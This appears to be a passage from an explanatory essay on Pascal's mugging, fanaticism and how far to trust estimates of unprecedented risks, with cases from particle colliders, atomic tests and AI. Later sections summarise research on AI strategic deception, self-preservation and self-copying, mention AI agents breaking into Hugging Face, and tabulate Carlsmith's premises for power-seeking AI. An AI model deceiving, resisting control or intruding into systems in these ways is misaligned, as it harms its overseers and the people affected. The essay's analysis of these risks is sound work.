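Tarsney shows that the answer can change once we include a person's uncertainty about the rest of the universe. Suppose she cares about the total amount of good in the universe and is very unsure how much there is. For any target total, a successful gamble lifts the universe over the target if the rest of the universe falls short by up to two lives' worth of good. A failed gamble drops the universe below the target if the rest exceeds it by less than one life's worth. The first range is twice as wide as the second. If her uncertainty is spread widely enough, it is also about twice as probable, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching each target and therefore dominates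 doing nothing.

Dominance agrees less closely with expected value for long shots. In Tarsney's example, the person is 95 per cent sure of the background total to within 500 lives either way, and a gamble has a 50 per cent chance of losing one life. If it might instead save two lives, expected value favours it when the chance of success is above 25 per cent, and dominance requires it above about 25.2 per cent. If it might save 2,000 lives, the thresholds are 0.025 per cent and about 0.3 per cent, so dominance requires more than ten times the probability. When the alternative is saving one life for certain, dominance never requires a long shot whose probability is below a certain threshold, however many lives it might save. Tarsney thinks this threshold is probably no higher than one in a billion.

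Below that level, a donor may choose either the gamble or the certain benefit. This fits the common feeling that paying for a tiny chance of a huge benefit is optional. But it means that how she should give to charity depends partly on how unsure she is about distant galaxies, which few people would think relevant. If she is much less sure than Tarsney's cautious figure assumes, his rule will also require her to accept gambles with a much smaller chance of success. He accepts this because he trusts dominance more than intuitions about which gambles are too extreme.

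### Timid, reckless or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of valuing risky prospects has at least one unpleasant feature. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ten-year ticket that works with probability 0.999, then a hundred-year ticket that works with probability 0.999², and so on.

| Swaps accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
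|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like a bargain, but anyone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

A theory is timid if it sometimes lets a person refuse a very slightly lower probability of winning in exchange for a bigger prize, no matter how much bigger the prize is. It is reckless if it recommends giving up any sure thing for a chance, however tiny, of a big enough prize, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. It is intransitive if it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. *Summary*, Francis's plain-language account of the paper, gives everyday examples. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a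 loan shark for a party because you might win the lottery tomorrow.

Under a theory that isn't timid, each swap in a chain like the devil's is an improvement, provided the prize grows fast enough. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless. Capping value or ignoring probabilities below a threshold leads to timidity. A leverage penalty doesn't help, because the story specifies the odds. Giving up transitivity avoids both timidity and recklessness, but someone with circular preferences might pay for one trade after another and end up back where she started.

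We could also refuse to choose. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a response to the paradox, treats decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge and that people may then stop using. People managed without it for most of history. But this leaves open how huge the values must be before a government should stop using it.

### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers think fanaticism is the least bad option. Suppose we can either give a benefit to one person, chosen at random from a million, or take a one in a million chance of giving everyone a slightly larger benefit. Each person has a one in a million chance of benefiting either way, but the benefit is larger under the second option. So the second option seems better for everybody, even though it will almost certainly help nobody. The same reasoning works for any larger number of people.

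The argument assumes that if a prospect is better for each person, it is better overall. Someone who thinks it matters that at least one person actually benefits could reject this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the argument supports only a weaker form of fanaticism unless we add further assumptions.

Philosophers including Hayden Wilkinson, who defended fanaticism in 2022, have discussed a related argument against the view that value has a limit. Whether a risk is worth taking to save people here should not depend on how many people live in a distant galaxy that we can't affect. But if value has a limit, the answer can depend on this, because a crowded galaxy might bring the total close to the limit and make further lives count for almost nothing.

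There are serious arguments against always maximising expected value. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. A fanatic who maximises expected value would therefore pay a fee to swap any prize she won for another ticket. She knows this before she plays, so she has a reason to pay somebody not to tell her what she has won.

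Fanaticism is also hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle uncertainty about values by maximising expected utility, giving any credence to a reckless theory makes them reckless too.

### Which real cases are Pascalian?

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticises how people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. Gregory Lewis argues that a one-in-a-million probability is too high for the term, because people routinely and sensibly act on risks of that size.

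Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis thinks that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for it in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. Astronomers look for dangerous asteroids, although Lewis puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" at around one in a million to one in ten million per century. He doesn't claim that a probability of one in 10⁶⁰ would also justify precautions, and he considers one in ten billion reasonably Pascalian.

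People take these precautions, but that doesn't prove they should, and Lewis admits that we may insure ourselves too heavily. If so, we are making the ordinary mistake of paying more for precautions than they are worth, which is no reason to ignore such risks on principle. His examples do have an advantage over predictions about new technology, because airlines and astronomers can count past failures and impacts.

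Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a similar case about research on AI safety. He imagined someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a century, and a 30 per cent chance that harder and earlier work could solve the safety problem. If five researchers who spend their careers on the problem raise the chance of a solution by a hundredth of that 30 per cent, or 0.3 percentage points, they have a 0.03 per cent chance of making the difference together, or 0.006 per cent each (about 1 in 17,000).

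Wiblin accepted that these numbers might be far too optimistic, and said critics should then dispute the numbers instead of calling the work a mugging. That is fair, but the work could still count as a mugging once the numbers are corrected. If all three estimates are ten times too high, each researcher's chance is about 1 in 17 million, well below Lewis's one in a million.

A commenter replied that some advocates do argue from tiny probabilities. Anyone who says that reducing extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent would outweigh every other good cause is making a Pascalian argument, even if the risk itself is large.

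### The chance of disaster and the chance of preventing it

In 2026 a contributor to LessWrong argued that both sides had often focused on the chance of catastrophe, when they should have considered the chance that acting would prevent it. People who call AI safety a mugging often hear in reply that catastrophe is likely. But suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but this is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't do what he says.

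The relevant figure for the action threshold is rp, where p is the probability of the danger and r is the share of it that your action would remove. A high p can't make up for an r of practically zero. The contributor still thought that an individual's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe was high enough, partly because most readers are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is weak evidence, since a great many people have such connections and very few of them influence presidents.

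Others objected that work meant to prevent a catastrophe might help to cause one. If a project has a 3 in 100,000 chance of preventing a disaster and a 2 in 100,000 chance of causing one, the net reduction in risk is only 1 in 100,000. If nobody can tell which chance is larger, the project has the same problem as Pascal's wager, where nobody can tell whether a god who rewards belief is more likely than one who rewards doubt.

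Defenders of AI safety work often compare it with voting. Lewis cites estimates that one vote's chance of deciding an election is between 1/n and 10/n, where n is the number of voters. At the low end, the chance is one in ten million in an election with ten million voters. If the better government would be worth £200 to each of ten million people, the vote is worth £200 on average to the public as a whole. In a larger country, the vote's average value stays about the same because the result affects more people but the chance of deciding it is smaller. This fall in probability is what the leverage penalty requires.

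One participant in the 2026 discussion rejected this comparison because everyone who votes helps to keep democracy going, even if the result would have been the same without them. He also rejected a comparison with cancer research. Cancer researchers make several useful advances every year, so each has a reasonable chance of contributing to one and can usually see whether it worked. People who work on AI safety find it harder to make a difference and to know whether they have. That is a reason to lower r, but it doesn't show by how much.

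### What a person and a government can each do

Some people replied to the coin example that the dispute is usually about what society should do. If the chance of catastrophe is high and governments could reduce it substantially, then a government that acts is not acting on a tiny probability, however unlikely it is that any one citizen will make the difference.

Small chances can also add up. If 10,000 researchers each reduce the risk of a catastrophe by one in a million, together they reduce it by one percentage point. If they all followed a rule of ignoring one-in-a-million chances, they would lose the whole benefit. This is the partition problem again, except that the probability is divided among people instead of minutes.

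Chances don't always add up, however. If a million people each paid Bostrom's mugger, they would be no more likely to get a miracle than Pascal was, because the mugger either has magic powers or he doesn't. So one test of whether a long shot is Pascalian is whether the chance of success grows as more people join in. Safety research probably passes this test in part, because separate projects can each remove some of the risk. But if they all depend on the same mistaken idea, they will all fail, however many people work on them.

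By expected value alone, an unlikely project is about as worthwhile for a person as for a government, because a researcher who provides a ten-thousandth of the effort contributes about a ten-thousandth of the benefit. But a person has only one career, and may reasonably want to spend it on work she can expect to succeed, or to put her family first. A health minister who funds hundreds of projects can expect some to succeed even if most fail, so he has less excuse for avoiding projects that are unlikely to succeed.

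Some governments are in much the same position as a single voter. A small country with no AI companies can do little to make foreign developers more careful. But it may improve the chance that enough other countries will join a treaty to make the rules work if it joins too.

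## How far can we trust estimates and arguments about unprecedented events?

Thought experiments about muggers and magic tickets come with stated odds. For a real event that has never happened, someone has to work out the odds by argument, and the argument may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how much this can matter. If a safety report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion, that figure is the chance assuming the report's reasoning is sound. To estimate the overall chance, a reader must also allow for model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or model behind the estimate is mistaken.

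### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the reported probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion, the argument behind that figure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total probability. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

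A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

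Some mistakes are in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Other mistakes are in the model, which may leave out something that matters, or in the underlying theory, and rechecking the arithmetic won't reveal them. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody knew then that radioactive decay was heating it.

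The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. A flaw in an argument for safety is not in itself evidence of danger. If an engineer makes a mistake in proving that a bridge will stand, the bridge usually stands anyway. In the table, the report's figure stays at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw stays at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
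|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |

So the thousandfold increase depends on the 1 in 1,000 in the first row, which Ord and colleagues simply assumed. But they did show that nobody can quote the report's figure as the risk without some reason to think the danger is remote even if the report is wrong.

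They accept that their own argument may be mistaken. But even if there is a 90 per cent chance that readers should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value, a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is one in a million raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million. They also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that a dropped pencil won't destroy the world. Nobody knows of any way it could, so holding the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out.

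### Particle colliders

That reply does not work for particle colliders, because physicists have proposed ways in which one might destroy the world. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start RHIC, a collider that smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that it would create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, the physicist Frank Wilczek said this was not credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might produce strangelets. These are hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. A strangelet of the wrong kind could turn nearby nuclei into more strange matter until it had converted the whole Earth.

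In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and a colleague listed four conditions that would all have to hold for strange matter to pose a danger. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, collisions would have to be able to make such lumps, and the lumps would have to carry a negative charge. They gave reasons to doubt each condition. Two other physicists, Glashow and Wilson, considered a similar series of conditions in a passage reprinted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), and concluded that if all of them held, "there just might be a problem".

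The reviewers also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived about 10²⁸ high-energy collisions between iron nuclei caused by cosmic rays hitting its surface. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used the rate at which stars explode to estimate that the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, which they called safe.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied probabilities that a physics experiment would kill everyone by the world's population, then about six billion. A chance of 1 in 50 million gives 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, gives 60,000. No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Comparing a small chance of a huge loss with other dangers requires some calculation of this kind, although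 the leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the two numbers.

The CERN group also made a plainer mistake when it said its bound meant that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. The bound allowed up to a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth in every ten years of running, so over 500 million years the total risk could be as high as 63 per cent. The Brookhaven group had said that some of its bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". It withdrew this after Kent objected, and in its revised review it declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had relied partly on the first version when it let the experiments go ahead, and he knew of no effort to tell the government about the revision.

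The physicists had calculated upper bounds on the risk, which Kent stresses are consistent with a true risk of zero, so Kent's figures don't mean that anyone expected 120 deaths. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on physical theory. They pointed out that critics could explain away the evidence from the Moon only by making odd assumptions about strangelets, and that these assumptions would not make RHIC any more likely to produce one. In the terms of the formula, they were arguing that the risk was tiny even if the evidence from space was unsound. This is the right kind of argument, though they did not put a number on that risk.

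Even so, their case had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005. The survival of the Earth and Moon is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left on a destroyed planet to study the question. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, but by then RHIC had been running for five years on the uncorrected argument. Ord and colleagues add that the argument in the CERN group's paper has about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the paper would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out.

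The same worries returned in 2008, when CERN was finishing a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) considered whether it might make microscopic black holes. This is impossible under general relativity but possible under some theories with extra dimensions of space. Such black holes should evaporate almost at once, by a process that Stephen Hawking predicted but nobody had observed. If they didn't, cosmic rays should already have made plenty of them, because cosmic-ray collisions with Earth alone have been equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. But cosmic rays arrive very fast, so a black hole they made might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense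 enough to stop even the fast black holes and have survived.

Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach because each argument covers some of what the previous one leaves open. If three arguments each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million, provided the failures were independent, which they seldom are. For example, Kent had noted that the evidence from space about RHIC depended on some of the same theoretical assumptions it was meant to support.

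They still thought the LHC's safety case was incomplete. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it is flawed must then be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. This seems too harsh, because a disaster would have required extra dimensions of the right size and black holes that don't evaporate, as well as a mistake about dense stars. A figure far below 0.15 per cent therefore looks reasonable. At the other extreme, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC review, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That much confidence in an argument would be justified only if physicists made no more than one serious mistake in 10⁴⁰ arguments like it.

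The dispute also produced practical advice. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before the next experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he wanted some people assigned to look for flaws in the safety case. Ord and colleagues similarly proposed that one team assess the risk while another plays devil's advocate.

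Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that a risk depends on its impact as well as its probability. He thinks the physicists' reassurances would meet far more resistance today. But he also thinks that before people act on a tiny probability, they should be confident about the rough size of both the probability and the impact, and should look for other hypotheses that would score just as highly.

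### Setting fire to the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project had faced a similar question before they tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. They considered whether the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would make more of them fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller made the case against this in an August 1946 report. They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. According to the summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the losses exceed the gains at any temperature. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose one that exaggerated the danger, so a moderate error was unlikely to reverse the result. However, the historian who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog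 points out that their last paragraphs are less confident. There the three men mention a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommend further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

Arthur Compton's famous figure for the risk is much harder to defend than the report. In an interview published in 1959, Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time of the test, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced that figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe replied through a colleague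 that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. The physicists had a good argument, but it did not yield a probability, and the precise figure made what they knew sound more exact and more alarming than it was.

Later work supported them. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and seawater with twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

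In March 1954, though, American bomb designers got a different calculation badly wrong. They expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high. But they were trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that their result was on the safe side of a threshold, so their estimate could be off by some margin without changing the conclusion.

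### When the alarming estimate is the doubtful one

Doubt about an argument lowers a high estimate, as well as raising a low one. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50 per cent. If the argument has a 40 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 1 per cent, the overall risk is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 1, or about 30 per cent.

Karnofsky made a related point in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, a charity evaluator he co-founded. He argued that a rough estimate of how much good a project would do should move us only part of the way from what we believed beforehand towards the estimate, and that the rougher it is, the less it should move us.

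The standard formula for combining a prior with an estimate shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the value of most projects follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a project worth 2 is already unusually good. Somebody estimates that a new project is worth E, and the standard deviation of the error in the estimate is s. If the errors also follow a bell curve, our best guess should now be

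E / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 100 with an error of 100 gives a best guess of 100/10,001, or about 0.01, while an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 gives about 0.1. So when the error grows in proportion to the claim, a larger claim should lead us to a smaller best guess. With better evidence, such as an estimate of 100 with an error of 1, the best guess rises to 50. Karnofsky used this argument to justify resisting Pascal's mugging.

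The result depends on using a bell curve as the prior, which makes a project worth 100 practically impossible before anyone has looked at it. Some vaccines and inventions have done thousands of times more good than the typical project. A prior with a fatter tail would allow for this and shrink large estimates much less. People who think AI might be as important as the industrial revolution, as Karnofsky later did, are in effect saying that the tail is fat.

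Even unbiased estimates mislead people who pick the most impressive one, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. If ten projects are equally good and the estimates have an error of 1, the best-looking project will on average look about 1.5 better than it is. With a hundred projects, the gap is about 2.5. Similarly, someone who compares a hundred speculative dangers and worries about whichever looks worst tends to overestimate that danger. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's solution and expresses doubt that a formula can fix the problem, because people rarely know what prior to put into it. Without a prior they can't calculate an exact correction, but they can still safely assume that the most striking estimate in a long list is exaggerated.

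### Are AI risk probabilities any use to governments?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI are too poor to use. They see three possible sources for such an estimate: past cases, theory and personal judgement. Nobody can count past cases, because AI has never caused an extinction and no reference class closely resembles such an event. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop. That leaves personal judgement, and they argue that putting a number on a hunch makes it look like a measurement.

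A good record on ordinary questions is only weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities accurately. Suppose a certain type of disaster happens in 1 in 100 cases, but a forecaster always puts the probability at 1 in 1,000. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that no disaster happens in 100 cases, and the forecaster's tenfold error then goes unnoticed.

But governments still have to decide what to do, even if they ignore the estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned of danger before the launch that destroyed it. Doing nothing is also a choice, so decision-makers have to work with rough probabilities. A minister who rejects a precaution that would be worthwhile if the probability of disaster were above 0.5 per cent is acting as if it were lower,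 whether or not she says so.

Aryeh Englander made a similar objection in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil. He asked how the essay could say that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if forecasts are so unreliable. He added that uncertainty does not show that restrictions are right either.

Neither reply makes the estimates better, but they do suggest using a range. If credible estimates run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, a precaution with an action threshold of 0.05 per cent is worthwhile on every estimate, and one with a threshold of 20 per cent is worthwhile on none. It matters who is right only for precautions with thresholds within that range. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates. Their criticism applies most strongly to people who use a single figure to justify something drastic.

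### Grading the evidence

Researchers can also assess how good the evidence is without turning it into a probability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does this for the fear that developers will become unable to predict or steer their systems. It examines 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself.

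Three of the researchers separately rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of the ability, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study that failed badly on any of these criteria counted as speculative, and one that mostly raised minor doubts counted as weak evidence for or against the property.

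Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They emphasise that this describes the evidence, not the probability, so it doesn't mean the danger is unlikely. Strategic deception had the broadest support, though it was unclear whether the systems were pursuing a goal or repeating patterns triggered by an artificial prompt. The two studies of self-copying gave conflicting evidence. The evidence on situational awareness (roughly, whether a system knows what it is and what is happening to it) was slightly unfavourable. Stricter scoring would have changed that verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible".

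That last result shows how much judgement goes into the grades. The researchers also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive findings, and three of the six list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. For both reasons, we would expect a more alarming verdict than the one they gave. But they covered only systems available up to mid-2025, which excludes the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later. They also warn that nobody could responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions, so the evidence may never be strong enough for a high grade even if the danger is real.

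Grading helps readers see which experiments to improve and keeps weak studies from passing as strong ones. But a government can't tell whether "weakly plausible" meets its threshold for action. The researchers say that weak evidence of a catastrophic danger justifies investing in better tests. That is sensible, but the conclusion depends on the stakes and the low cost of testing as much as on the grade.

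### Arguments that nobody in the room can refute

Non-specialists often meet arguments that seem wrong but can't find the mistake. In a 2013 essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander described reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rearranged ancient history to fit a theory of cosmic disasters. Velikovsky convinced him, then the critics convinced him that Velikovsky was obviously wrong, and then a reply to the critics convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all. After reading several other eccentric historians whose theories were all persuasive but incompatible, he decided to trust the experts on ancient history over his own reactions to the arguments.

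Bayes' rule supports his policy. If he finds 95 per cent of true theories convincing and 90 per cent of false ones, being convinced multiplies the odds by only 95/90, or about 1.06. A theory that had a 1 per cent chance of being true before he was convinced still has about a 1 per cent chance afterwards. His policy differs from the absurdity heuristic because it rests on his own poor record at judging such arguments, and it need not extend to subjects where he can tell good arguments from bad. He also saw a drawback to everybody adopting it. People who follow arguments to strange conclusions are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but they are also the ones who discover that something everyone believes is false.

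Karnofsky drew a distinction in 2014 that suggests a less drastic policy. In sequence thinking, a person breaks a decision into a chain of questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several separate points of view and limits how much any one of them can count, especially if it is shaky. Suppose a donor is choosing between bed nets and a project to prevent a distant catastrophe. By one calculation, the project is a million times better. In sequence thinking, that calculation would decide the matter even if she gave it only a 1 per cent chance of being right. In cluster thinking, she might weigh it against other considerations, such as the project's lack of feedback and the poor record of similar calculations.

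Karnofsky preferred cluster thinking for final decisions, but valued sequence thinking for generating ideas and making assumptions explicit. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* adds that we should be more hesitant to act on a probability when we are less sure of the reasoning behind it, even if the number is the same. This conflicts with strict expected-value reasoning, in which only the final probability matters. One defence of this hesitation is that people with shaky reasoning usually haven't finished adjusting their estimates.

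Cluster thinking can lead people to reject a correct argument because several other perspectives count against it. In October 1939, Colonel Adamson could have found several reasons to doubt Szilard's bomb, but a single argument about neutrons was right. The method works better for decisions about spending large sums than for decisions about small ones, such as $2,000 for graphite.

In his 2025 essay *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes judging a style of argument by how hard it is to misuse it to justify whatever you already wanted to do. Arguments from benefits in the far future do badly on this test, because a clever person can tell a story in which almost any action leads to those benefits, and nobody can check it. So does the argument that something is inevitable and we might as well be the ones to do it. AI developers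 have used both. Buterin's remedies include keeping firm rules against certain acts, even when an argument for breaking them seems sound, and avoiding jobs and investments that reward particular conclusions.

We can use the test to judge how much to trust a type of argument, but a type that people often abuse can still lead to a true conclusion. The test applies to alarmed arguments as well as enthusiastic ones. "This could end humanity, so we must have emergency powers" is about as easy to misuse as "this could save humanity, so we must build it first".

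### Multiplying six premises

Dividing a long argument into premises and giving each a probability can make the argument easier to check. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this in 2021 for the claim that AI systems seeking power against their makers' wishes will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true.

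| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
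| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10. The estimate is a product of several probabilities, so modest changes in each can produce a shift that large. If we raise each of his original probabilities by ten percentage points (and treat the last as certain), the result is about 13 per cent. If we lower each by ten points, it is 1.6 per cent. Few people can tell whether their credence in such a premise should be 40 or 50 per cent, so the method can't distinguish 2 per cent from 10.

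Critics also argue that splitting an event into a long chain of stages makes its estimated probability too low, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican nominee for president. He gave each about a 50 per cent chance, for a total of about 2 per cent, and Trump won the nomination. One mistake is to forget that each stage's probability assumes success in the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages is evidently stronger than people thought, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be well above a half. People are also reluctant to give any stage 95 per cent, and multiplying a few lower estimates makes the event look very unlikely. Sometimes an event can also happen without passing through every stage.

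The same technique can produce a high estimate. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to Carlsmith that disaster can happen in many ways, whereas a good outcome needs many things to go right. If avoiding catastrophe took six successes, each with an 80 per cent chance, humanity would have only a 26 per cent chance of avoiding it. Someone can test how much the framing affects her answer by doing the calculation both ways. If she gets a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe from one list of steps and 74 per cent from the other, at least one list contains probabilities she doesn't really believe, and comparing them will help her find which.

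### Experts who have not studied the argument

Someone who can't judge an argument herself may ask what experts think. But when experts in a neighbouring field dismiss a strange claim, its supporters often reply that the experts haven't engaged with the arguments, and that most people who have are convinced. In a 2019 post, *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell worries that people stop reading when an argument stops seeming plausible, so the people who finish it mostly agree with it.

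Suppose an argument has ten parts, and at each part a fifth of the remaining readers decide it has gone wrong and give up. Of 1,000 people who start, about 107 finish, and all of them accept the conclusion. Someone who surveys only those who finished will find unanimous support, even though about 893 people rejected some part of the argument. This would happen whether or not the argument was sound.

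The people who gave up may be wrong. Some may have stopped because they were busy or the subject embarrassed them, and an expert who rejects a summary may never have seen the best version of the argument. Their opinion counts for more if they can say which step they reject and know that step's subject. An economist who has never read Carlsmith may be a good judge of whether companies will have strong incentives to deploy the AI systems he describes, but she has no special authority on whether a trained system will seek power.

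Supporters of a claim can get better evidence by choosing knowledgeable people regardless of their opinions and paying them to study the whole case, including the best objections. Some forecasting tournaments have tried something close to this. If most of the initial doubters change their minds, the supporters were right to complain about lack of engagement. The supporters need another explanation for the disagreement if the doubters still disagree after studying the case.

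## What has the dispute over advanced AI shown so far?

Researchers have tested what happens when doubters study the whole case. In 2022 and 2023, they asked people who disagreed about the dangers of AI to spend weeks or months studying each other's arguments, and recorded the participants' probability estimates. Some of the participants' shorter-term predictions can now be checked against events, so we can also see who judged the pace of progress better.

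### The 2022 tournament

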